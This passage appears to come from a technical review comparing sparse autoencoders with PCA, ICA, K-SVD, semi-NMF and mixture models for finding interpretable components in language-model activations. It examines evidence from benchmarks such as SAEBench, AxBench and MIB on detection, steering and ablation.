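2. For each component, subtract its mean on the other articles from its mean on World articles. Keep the k components with the largest differences.
3. Train a logistic regression classifier on those k numbers.
4. Measure its accuracy on new articles.

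With k = 1, accuracy is high only if a single component tracks the topic, while with k = 5 it can also be high when the information is spread over up to five components. SAEBench has 35 such tasks from five datasets, each with 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

Feature absorption can make a component fail without anyone noticing. Suppose an SAE has one latent for World news and another for the war in Iraq. Every article about the war is also a World article, so activating both latents is redundant. The code is sparser if the Iraq latent also writes the World direction and the World latent stays off for those articles. The World latent then looks like a general detector but misses articles about the war. A latent for harmful requests could miss one kind of harmful request in the same way.

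To measure absorption, researchers train a linear probe for the concept and use its direction as the reference. Suppose an article's activation has a projection of 10 onto this direction, of which the World latent contributes 6 and other latents contribute 3. The absorption score for this article is 3/(3 + 6), or about 0.33. SAEBench runs the test on the first letters of words, where labels are easy to obtain, and reports one minus the average score. The measure suits only sparse dictionaries, because PCA normally needs many components to rebuild any given direction and would appear to have severe absorption even if no component had taken over part of another's role.

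Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether a few components contain most of the information about one topic and little about the others. The researcher trains a classifier for each topic on the model's activations, finds the N components that matter most to the classifier for one topic, such as World, and sets their coefficients to zero. If the World classifier's accuracy falls by 30 percentage points and the others' accuracy falls by an average of 2, the score for World is 0.28. The final score is the average over all topics. SAEBench itself uses occupations and product categories as the topics. TPP runs the classifiers directly on the edited activations, so it doesn't show whether the edit changes the model's output.

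### Descriptions of PCA and ICA components

Cunningham and colleagues used an earlier version of automatic interpretability scoring, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. In this version, a language model predicts how strongly a component activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 components from each method: an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions, PCA, ICA, random directions, and the residual stream's own coordinates.

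The SAE scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but it was comparable to ICA by layer 4 and barely better than the alternatives in the final layer. Even the SAE's scores were modest. The first five latents in its layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31. The latent that scored 0.55 responded to words beginning with "w", while the one that scored −0.11 had the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object".

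Liu and Han's objection to standard, unoptimized FastICA applies to this comparison. FastICA converged so slowly that Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to only about 4 million residual-stream activations. The objection does not apply to PCA, which had as much data as the SAE and also scored below it.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the PCA comparison on a larger scale. They fitted PCA to 200 million activations and treated each component as an SAE latent. The public Gemma Scope SAEs scored well above PCA, individual MLP neurons and residual-stream coordinates on automatic interpretability. The researchers kept all the PCA components, so the reconstruction was perfect, but each token had about as many active components as the activation has dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B that is 2,304, compared with 20 to 200 active latents for a typical SAE.

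The SAEs also did better than PCA in k-sparse probing, and their lead grew substantially as k rose from 1 to 5. Part of this lead may come from how the test selects components. Step 2 above compares raw differences between group means, but PCA coefficients have very different variances. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 10 and its group means differ by 1, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and its means differ by 0.9. The test selects the first, although, assuming bell-shaped distributions, it can separate two equally common classes with an accuracy of only about 52 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent for the second. Dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation before the selection would remove this disadvantage.

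### K-SVD on six tests

Valentin and colleagues ran DB-KSVD, their fast version of K-SVD, on six SAEBench tests. These were automatic interpretability, k-sparse probing, absorption, the editing test from the previous section, and two others.

One metric, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations. Suppose the prediction loss is normally 2.5, rises to 12.5 when the activations are set to zero, and is 2.7 with the reconstructions. The dictionary then recovers 9.8 of the 10-point increase, or 98 per cent.

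The other test is spurious correlation removal (SCR). The researcher trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns gender along with occupation. The researcher then removes the components most associated with gender and measures how much this improves accuracy on a balanced set of biographies.

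With 4,096 components on Gemma 2 2B, DB-KSVD did better than a basic ReLU SAE on every test except automatic interpretability and one of the k-sparse probing results. It was also generally competitive with newer SAE designs, except on automatic interpretability. A Stanford AI Lab summary describes it as competitive on all six tests, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. With 16,384 components, DB-KSVD had better absorption scores than almost all the SAEs.

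Valentin and colleagues suspect that DB-KSVD's weaker interpretability comes from components that point in almost the same direction. If two components are nearly identical, the search may use one for some World articles and the other for the rest, so neither has a simple description. They tried a nested version, modelled on Matryoshka SAEs, and found that it had fewer near-duplicates. At 4,096 components, it improved interpretability and absorption but slightly lowered loss recovered and SCR. At 16,384 components, the improvement in interpretability largely disappeared.

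Another possible cause is that about half of DB-KSVD's coefficients are negative, compared with about 5 per cent when the same search uses an SAE's dictionary. A component whose coefficient is positive for one kind of text and negative for another needs two descriptions.

Valentin and colleagues also compared DB-KSVD with SAEs on DINOv2, an image model, using matching pursuit to find the coefficients for both. On the larger DINOv2 model with 32 active components, DB-KSVD explained 82 per cent of the variance and the SAE 79 per cent, and both had interpretability scores of about 0.80. DB-KSVD's better reconstruction did not give a closer match between single components and human categories in this test. When a classifier used only the best component for each type of object, its accuracy was 0.93 with the SAE and 0.89 with DB-KSVD. The gap shrank when the classifier could use more components.

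Valentin and colleagues suggest that both algorithms may be near the theoretical limit for the problem, because they scored similarly on the language models despite being very different. The tests may also be too noisy to show a difference between them. When Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each, most SAEBench scores varied more between seeds and training checkpoints than between variants.

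### ICA against public SAEs

Liu and Han ran k-sparse probing and TPP on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They split each ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative end so that a classifier could use either one.

In k-sparse probing, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs on all three models and consistently beat PCA. It also beat ITDA, which builds a dictionary without the usual SAE training. On Gemma 2 2B, Liu and Han also tested Matryoshka SAEs cut down to smaller dictionaries. These scored below ICA, so a small dictionary alone doesn't explain ICA's good results.

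Liu and Han conclude that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to concepts than variance. The comparison with PCA supports this, but the selection rule may also favor ICA. Whitening gives every ICA component the same variance, so the components with the largest mean differences tend to be those that separate the classes best.

In TPP, ICA scored higher than the public SAEs on all three models when the researchers removed a small or medium number of components. When they removed many, ICA lost this advantage and sometimes scored lower than the SAEs. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. For Gemma 2 2B, 500 features make up 3 per cent of an SAE with 16,384 latents, but at least 11 per cent of the ICA features, even counting the two ends of each component separately. Removing that much of the ICA representation is bound to damage other topics too.

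Liu and Han warn against relying on TPP alone and cite Chanin's audit of SAEBench. Chanin first measured how much each score changes when the same SAE is retested with a different random seed. The table shows the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95 per cent level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| K-sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
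| K-sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is almost as large as the average score. Averaging over several runs would reduce the noise, but a more serious problem is that TPP may not measure how well an SAE recovers the true features when few latents are removed. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and compared their TPP scores with how closely their dictionaries matched those features. The correlation was −0.03 with 10 latents removed, 0.46 with 100, and 0.60 with 500.

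As a control, he ran TPP on rarer features that the SAEs were too small to learn. A good test should show no correlation for these features, but the correlations were even higher, at 0.42, 0.75 and 0.71. On Gemma 2 2B, TPP scores with 50 or more latents removed fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

ICA's lead in TPP and the SAEs' recovery at large N are therefore both weak evidence about which method isolates concepts better. Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR at all. In his artificial data, a dictionary made of the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

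K-sparse probing did much better in the audit, so ICA's result on that test deserves more weight. Probing scores generally rose with dictionary quality, and the 113-dataset version was the most reliable test Chanin examined. Liu and Han used the smaller default version. At k = 1, a single run of that version can't reliably distinguish ICA from an SAE unless their scores differ by at least about 0.035, assuming ICA scores are as noisy as SAE scores.

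### What people found in ICA components

Liu and Han also had people examine 50 randomly selected, converged ICA components from each of the three models. For each component, an annotator used the top passages to propose a label for the end with the strongest activation, then wrote new sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon, but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

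The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of the labels. A second expert tested those 127 with new sentences, fully supporting 121 and partly supporting the other six. The second expert had seen the original labels, so the two judgements were not independent. Liu and Han also did not run the same audit on SAE latents, PCA components or random directions. The results show that people can usually make sense of ICA components, but not that these are easier to understand than the alternatives.

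Most of the labels describe fairly simple patterns. The annotators classed 54 components as responding to particular words, 33 to phrases and 11 to surface features such as a word's first letter. Other labels were more abstract, such as one for a Gemma component that responds to references back to one of two alternatives.

Liu and Han measured how much context each component needs by cutting away earlier text to find the shortest passage that still kept the component among the 15 strongest. More strongly non-Gaussian components tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. This may matter for safety because whether a request is harmful often depends on the whole sentence. If concepts that depend on longer context correspond to less strongly non-Gaussian directions, ICA has less information for separating them.

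Liu and Han next looked for the SAE direction closest to each ICA component, ignoring sign. Most components had a moderately similar SAE direction. Among the 50 audited Gemma components, the median cosine similarity with the closest match was 0.43, an angle of about 65 degrees. The best match among 16,384 random directions in that space would have a similarity of about 0.09.

| Gemma component | Closest SAE direction | Activity of that SAE latent on the component's top passage |
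|---|---|---|
| "71" in contract numbers | 0.09 | Inactive |
| Accusation of bad behaviour | 0.43 | Active, 33rd strongest |
| Female-centred narrative | 0.73 | Active, 3rd strongest |

The two methods therefore overlap well beyond chance, but many ICA components have no close equivalent in the SAE. Each of these could be a concept the SAE missed, a mixture of several SAE latents, or noise. Cosine similarity alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

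The comparison also exposed errors in public SAE labels. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, described the SAE latent in the last row of the table as "positive affirmations and encouragement". Liu and Han found that its activation was 99.5 on a cheerful sentence about a woman's interests, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and about 41 on a sentence about a man who loves cars, football and video games. Encouragement alone would not explain the drop when only the gender changed, so even plausible automatic labels need to be tested on matched sentences.

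### When labels are available

The tests described so far compare unsupervised components with one another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) instead compares SAE latents with ordinary supervised methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling which news headlines had appeared on the front page. The paper uses Gemma 2 9B for the main experiments and repeats the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

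The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied directly to the activations.

To guard against lucky selections, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, then measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE classifiers added. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

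They had expected SAEs to help most when data was poor, because a classifier should overfit less with a few meaningful latents than with thousands of raw dimensions. They tried training sets of between 2 and 1,024 examples, classes as unbalanced as 5 to 95 per cent, and training data with up to half of the labels flipped. SAE classifiers gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. The SAE classifier for one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", used eight latents, including one described as relating to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the test data by 0.024. Readable latents can therefore help a researcher find what is wrong with a classifier, even if it isn't the most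 accurate one.

These results are compatible with SAEs' better scores on SAEBench. K-sparse probing limits every method to the same small number of components, and under that limit SAEs do better than residual-stream coordinates or PCA. By contrast, logistic regression in the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues could use all 3,584 dimensions of the activation. Someone who already has labels for a concept has little reason to limit a probe to a few components unless they want a detector they can interpret.

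Similarly, if ICA or K-SVD matches an SAE in k-sparse probing, that doesn't make it a better detector than logistic regression on the raw activations. Unlike the PCA baseline in SAEBench, the one here could combine many components and use the labels to choose how many to keep, so its inclusion doesn't show that individual PCA components match concepts.

### Safety concepts in these tests

Very little of this evidence concerns safety. The k-sparse probing tasks in SAEBench cover occupations, product categories, sentiment, human and programming languages, and news topics. The suite's only test involving dangerous knowledge is unlearning, which measures whether changing SAE latents can stop a model from answering questions about hazardous biology.

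For this test, Karvonen and colleagues compared how often each latent was active on hazardous biology texts and on ordinary Wikipedia articles. They discarded latents active on more than 0.1 or 1 per cent of the ordinary text, then selected the 10 or 20 most often active on the biology texts. Whenever one of these activated, they set it to a large negative value. The result was good if the model's accuracy dropped sharply on the biology questions but stayed at or above 99 per cent on unrelated subjects such as geography. They used only one set of dangerous questions because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on the other unlearning tests they considered.

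PCA and ICA components have nonzero coefficients on almost every token, so the first selection rule would discard all of them. A researcher could count a component as active only when its coefficient is unusually large, but that would be a different test. K-SVD has sparse coefficients and would suit the unlearning test better, but Valentin and colleagues did not include that test among their six. Liu and Han ran only k-sparse probing and TPP, neither of which includes a safety concept.

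A few of the ICA labels come close to describing safety-relevant features. Gemma has the component for accusations of bad behaviour, and Qwen has one for following or violating rules. The second expert supported both labels. But they describe what a text is about, so the Gemma component could activate on a news report about a fraud trial and might not activate when a model is deceiving its user.

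The example task closest to deception that Kantamneni and colleagues describe is judging whether the answer to a science question is correct. The prompts already contain the answers, so the task tests whether the model's activations separate true answers from false ones. Even a component that separated them perfectly would not distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

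## Testing whether components change the model's output

A component that detects a concept almost perfectly can still be a poor way to control it. In the earlier two-concept example, the concepts had the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the reading vector for the first was (1, −0.75), so a good linear probe would point in that direction. That vector equals 1.56 × (1, 0) − 0.94 × (0.6, 0.8), so adding it to an activation strengthens the first concept but also pushes the second far in the negative direction. Adding (1, 0) would change only the first concept.

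A good detector may have little effect on the output for other reasons. Later layers may not use information that an earlier layer left in the residual stream. The model may hold the same information in several places, so that deleting one copy changes little. Or the component may track something that merely accompanies the concept in the test data, such as the year in a prompt. Conversely, a direction that makes a model write about baseball can be inactive when the model reads about it.

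### Steering, ablation and interchange

Steering adds a multiple of the component to the activations while the model generates text. Too small a multiple has no effect, and too large a multiple makes the text incoherent, so a steering test has to try several multiples and score the quality of the text as well as the presence of the concept. A successful test shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction, because the edit may push activations well outside their usual range.

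Like targeted probe perturbation, ablation sets a component's coefficient to zero, but it tests whether the model's own output depends on the component.

An interchange test uses two prompts, such as one about Paris and one about Tokyo. The researcher runs the model on both, then copies the coefficients of the chosen components from the Tokyo run into the Paris run. If those components encode only the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. The expected answers are specific, so the test doesn't need a judge to rate the text. The copied values are also ones the model produced itself.

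### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering on the same concepts. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from the public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept had a training set of 144 examples, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept. The detection test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

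For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers intervened. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A response therefore scores zero if it never mentions the concept or ignores the question, even if its other ratings are high. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using five instructions and measured the score on five others.

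| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting means telling the model to include the concept in the steering test, and in the detection test it means asking a language model whether the concept is present. LoRA trains small matrices that modify the model's weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks at once.

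The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered slightly worse than PCA, as the two-concept example would suggest. Similarly, in the two SAE rows, using the labelled examples instead of the public description to choose a latent raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The dictionary therefore usually contained a good detector that choosing by public description had missed.

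The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. The small differences among the top methods are therefore weak evidence about how well each one captures a concept inside the model. In a harder version with only about 1 per cent positive examples, SAEs still did poorly and PCA's performance dropped substantially.

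The PCA result is weak evidence about how well PCA builds a dictionary, because Wu and colleagues gave it only one candidate direction per concept. They took the activations from the positive examples, subtracted the average, and kept the direction of greatest remaining variance. Subtracting the average removes much of what the positive examples have in common, and so a large part of the concept, before PCA starts. Including the negative examples made no significant difference. With them included, the concept does contribute to the variance, but PCA's first direction captures it only if it contributes more than anything else that varies in the text. The researchers did not search hundreds of PCA components for the best match to each concept, as they did with SAE latents, and they did not test ICA.

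The SAE also beat PCA less often than the steering scores suggest. Wu and colleagues compared the two concept by concept, counting each tie as half a win, and PCA's win rate was 43 per cent. Many of these comparisons were probably ties in which both methods scored at or near zero. Difference-in-means had a win rate of 59 per cent against the SAE, and prompting had one of 94 per cent.

### Choosing better latents

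Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions might explain part of the SAEs' weak performance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by replacing the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure was as follows:

1. For every latent, calculate the share of tokens in each post on which it is active.
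2. Predict that a post has a given tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and choose the threshold that works best.
3. Score each pair of latent and tag by how well the predictions match the users' tags.
4. Discard tags that appear fewer than 50 times, as well as latents that seem to have little influence on the output.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs.

The score in step 3 is a version of F1, a standard measure that combines false alarms and misses:

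F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. With Jørgensen and Hansen's settings, w is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1 per cent of posts, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. The procedure therefore favours latents that are active on much of a post when they are active at all.

They tested the selected latents on two layers of Gemma 2 9B, using AxBench's scoring rule but setting each latent to a fixed value instead of adding its direction. For several forums, the latents steered about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, but the gap had mostly closed on the rating of whether the concept was present. Randomly chosen latents with their public descriptions did about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement came from the selection and labels rather than from an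 easier test.

When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with its "alcohol" latent turned up replied "Bonsoir" and then warned that excessive drinking is harmful. The judge gave this answer a high score, 1.5 out of 2. The judge also scored some answers too low. With a latent labelled "training" turned up, the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, but the judge gave it zero for the concept.

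The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on those in AxBench, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than an automatically generated description of a latent. LoRA might also have scored higher on them for the same reason.

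The procedure also determines which concepts are tested. AxBench sampled concepts from a list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 pairs for which the SAE had the clearest match. Their result shows that good SAE latents can steer well, but not how likely an SAE is to have a good latent for a concept a safety team has already chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with public SAEs, so the result may not extend far beyond Gemma.

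Leaving out the test of a latent's influence on the output made only a modest difference, so matching latents to human tags was enough to find many that steer the model. In AxBench, choosing latents with labels did not improve steering. The results may differ because AxBench required a latent for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen could discard concepts without a good match. They also found little difference in steering between SAEs with different numbers of active latents.

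They did not run PCA or ICA components through the same procedure, although this would be possible with a threshold for counting a component as active in step 1. AxBench and its rebuttal show that feature selection matters a great deal for SAEs, but until someone runs this test, we won't know whether SAEs steer better than classical dictionaries whose components are selected the same way.

### Components made of neurons

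Shafran and colleagues' semi-NMF experiments are a more direct comparison because they tested whole sets of unsupervised components, each a small group of MLP neurons.

To test detection, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each component from the text that activated it most, then write five sentences that fit the description and five on unrelated topics. They measured the cosine similarity between the component and each token's activation, and kept the highest value in each sentence. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the average for the matching sentences to the average for the unrelated ones. Averages of 0.4 and 0.2 give a score of log 2, or 0.69, and equal averages give zero.

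Shafran and colleagues fitted 100, 200, 300 and 400 components on several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. More than three quarters of the components had positive scores. This is better than chance, but a positive score is not a demanding standard, since a description unrelated to its component would get one about half the time. Semi-NMF scored about as well as public SAEs trained on the MLP's output, and better than SAEs with 100 latents that the researchers trained on the same sentences as semi-NMF. Using more components usually improved the scores, but lowered them at layer 12 of Gemma.

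The researchers tested steering with only 100 components, and only on Llama and Gemma. They amplified a component while the model continued the words "I think that". They adjusted the strength until the model's next-token probabilities had shifted by a set amount, and repeated this for seven amounts and both signs of the component. This allows a fair comparison between methods whose components are scaled differently. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for concept and fluency, and each component's best result counted as its score.

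Semi-NMF steered better than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested. It often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, even though Shafran and colleagues computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each concept from 72 matching and 72 unrelated sentences. They suggest that the average of the matching sentences also includes unrelated properties those sentences happen to share, especially in early layers.

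Semi-NMF's win over the researchers' own small SAEs is weak evidence in its favor. They trained 252 of these SAEs with various settings, but weak sparsity gave components that were active too often, while strong sparsity left many latents dead. They acknowledge that more tuning could make small SAEs more competitive. The public SAEs are a stronger baseline, but they were trained on general text, and the researchers sampled 100 of their latents at random. The semi-NMF components came from sentences written to illustrate a few chosen concepts, so a larger share of them may have matched something easy to name and steer towards.

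The method of describing components may also have made the steering test easier in later layers. There, GPT-4o-mini wrote each description from the tokens that the component's direction makes more or less likely, and the test then checked whether adding the component produced text that fitted the description. High scores therefore partly result from how the descriptions were written, though this was also true for the SAEs. For difference-in-means, the description came first and the researchers had to find a direction for it, which is harder.

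In another experiment, Shafran and colleagues found components for the seven days of the week and separated the neurons shared by all seven from those belonging to only one. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the other days by between −1.7 and 0.6. Amplifying those specific to Tuesday raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and mainly made the other days less likely. This is better causal evidence than a steering score alone, because the components predicted which neurons would have a general effect and which a specific one.

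### Regions instead of directions

A later method is closer to k-means. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activation space into regions and gave each region its own small set of directions. For an activation in region k, the model is

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its directions, and z says how far the activation lies along each of them. K-means would keep only μₖ and lose the differences within a region.

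The part μₖ + Wₖz comes from factor analysis, a relative of PCA that also estimates a separate amount of noise for each dimension. A set of such models, one per region, is called a mixture of factor analyzers. Fitting it takes three steps:

1. Run k-means on a sample of activations and use the cluster centres as the starting values of μₖ.
2. Start each Wₖ with random numbers.
3. Adjust all the centres, directions, region weights and noise levels by gradient descent to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

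The model assigns each activation to regions by probability. If two regions are equally common, and an activation has density 0.03 under the first and 0.01 under the second, the model gives the first a probability of 75 per cent and the second 25 per cent. As with PCA when variances are equal, rotating the directions within a region together doesn't change the fit, so only the subspace they span is well defined.

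The researchers trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations, with ten directions per region. One region in Llama 3.1 8B covered film and book genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, while the region's individual directions favoured narrower groups of words, such as those related to fantasy or television. Broad concepts often occupied several regions. Of 670 regions the researchers checked, 61 per cent had at least one region on the same theme among their three nearest neighbours.

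To steer, they moved the activation part of the way to a region's centre:

new activation = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

One experiment compared steering with the mixture to adding SAE or difference-in-means directions, using 250 randomly chosen centres or latents at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The mixture roughly doubled the median steering score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at layer 8. Prompting and ReFT-r1 were still better. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

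Much of this advantage may depend on the type of edit. In a preliminary test on layer 18 of Gemma, the mixture scored 0.24 when the researchers moved activations towards its centres, but only 0.12 when they added the centres as directions. The SAE scored about 0.20 with addition and 0.18 with the other edit. Shafran and colleagues reasonably used the better edit for each method, but the mixture's centres would have scored lower than the SAE if they had used addition for both.

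They did not steer with ordinary k-means centres. That would have been the most useful control, because their steering used only the centres, which started out as k-means centres. If ordinary k-means centres worked equally well, the extra directions would be unnecessary for steering.

### One region or a sum of several

A mixture assumes that each activation comes from one region. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that an activation may instead be the sum of several parts. Suppose one concept adds (1, 0) to the activation and another adds (0, 1). When both are present, the activation is (1, 1). A mixture with a centre for each concept can give each a 50 per cent share, but the weighted average of the centres is then (0.5, 0.5). The shares represent uncertainty about which concept is present, so they cannot show that both are. The mixture could use a separate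 region for each combination, but as with k-means, the number of regions would grow very quickly with the number of concepts.

Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They created 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space, half of them single directions and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres, and added four factors together for each data point. They then measured how much of each factor's variation a method could recover.

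| Method | Average share of a factor's variation recovered |
|---|---|
| Block-sparse methods | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |
| Same mixture, with several regions added together | 0.88 |

The block-sparse methods proposed by Fel and colleagues work like an SAE that switches on small groups of directions instead of single ones. The last row shows that the mixture had learned useful subspaces, and that most of its failure came from combining them as if only one could be present.

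This experiment shows what happens if activations are sums, but the researchers built that assumption into the data. Their tests on real networks used vision models, so they don't show how language models behave. The reconstruction errors from Shafran and colleagues are some evidence in the mixture's favor. With 32,000 regions, the mixture rebuilt activations more accurately than a public SAE at two of the four layers tested and less accurately at the other two. But that mixture contains about 350,000 vectors, more than the SAEs do, and a few massive activations can dominate the average error.

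The objection also implies that steering towards a centre has a drawback. With α = 0.5, the edit halves everything else in the activation, including information the model may need for the rest of the sentence. This would be consistent with the mixture's lower fluency on Gemma, which averaged 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the SAE.

### Deleting what the model knows

One ablation study, *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), favours SAEs over both PCA and ICA. It measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and 9B assigned to the correct answer for prompts such as "The capital of Flanders is". It broke the MLP activations into components with each method, deleted every component whose coefficient was more than 30 per cent of the largest, and rebuilt the activations from the rest. The score is the proportional fall in probability, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.2 gives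 0.75.

On the 9B model, deleting SAE latents gave a score of about 0.78, roughly 1.3 times the score for ICA, which came second. The SAE latents also scored about twice as high as the ICA components on automatic interpretability. The SAE was also ahead of ICA and PCA on the 2B model, where its lead in the deletion test was 0.38 standard deviations over ICA, 0.70 over PCA, and 2.94 over random directions.

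The score combines the effect of the deletion with the effect of reconstruction errors. Chen and colleagues compared the final probability of the right answer with that of the unedited model, so a method could score higher because it reconstructs activations badly. If rebuilding the activations without deleting anything cut that probability from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, the method would start with a score of 0.5. Using the probability after reconstruction but before deletion as the baseline would remove this problem. The score also doesn't show that the deletion was specific, since removing enough of the activation would damage many unrelated answers too.

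The ICA baseline is also questionable. Chen and colleagues report using four times as many ICA components as the activation has dimensions. Classical ICA cannot return more components than dimensions, so it is unclear what they ran. They also used the kurtosis version of FastICA, which is sensitive to extreme tokens. The study is evidence that SAE latents matter for recalling facts, but their advantage over ICA may not persist with a better ICA fit, such as the one Liu and Han later developed.

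### Swapping one piece of information

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses interchange tests like the one with Paris and Tokyo. The editing test in SAEBench comes from RAVEL. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, combines RAVEL with other tasks. In one of these, which uses multiple-choice questions, the aim is to find where the model represents the position of the correct answer. If the correct answer is first in one question and third in another, copying that information from the second run to the first should make the model choose the third option.

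For both PCA and SAEs, MIB uses a training procedure called desiderata-based masking, which learns from labelled examples which components to swap. The table also includes masking applied to the raw coordinates of the activation, and distributed alignment search (DAS), a fully supervised method that learns the best subspace to swap. Shafran and colleagues added scores for their mixture and took the others from MIB.

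| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Raw coordinates | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
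| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

PCA and the SAE each won four of the eight comparisons. On RAVEL the differences were at most 3.6 points, while on the multiple-choice task PCA led by 13 points on Gemma and 9 on Llama. This is the fairest causal comparison of PCA and SAEs in these studies, and it shows no general advantage for SAEs. It also gives little reason to use either when labels are available, since masking the raw coordinates beat the SAE in six of the eight cases and DAS beat both PCA and the SAE in all eight.

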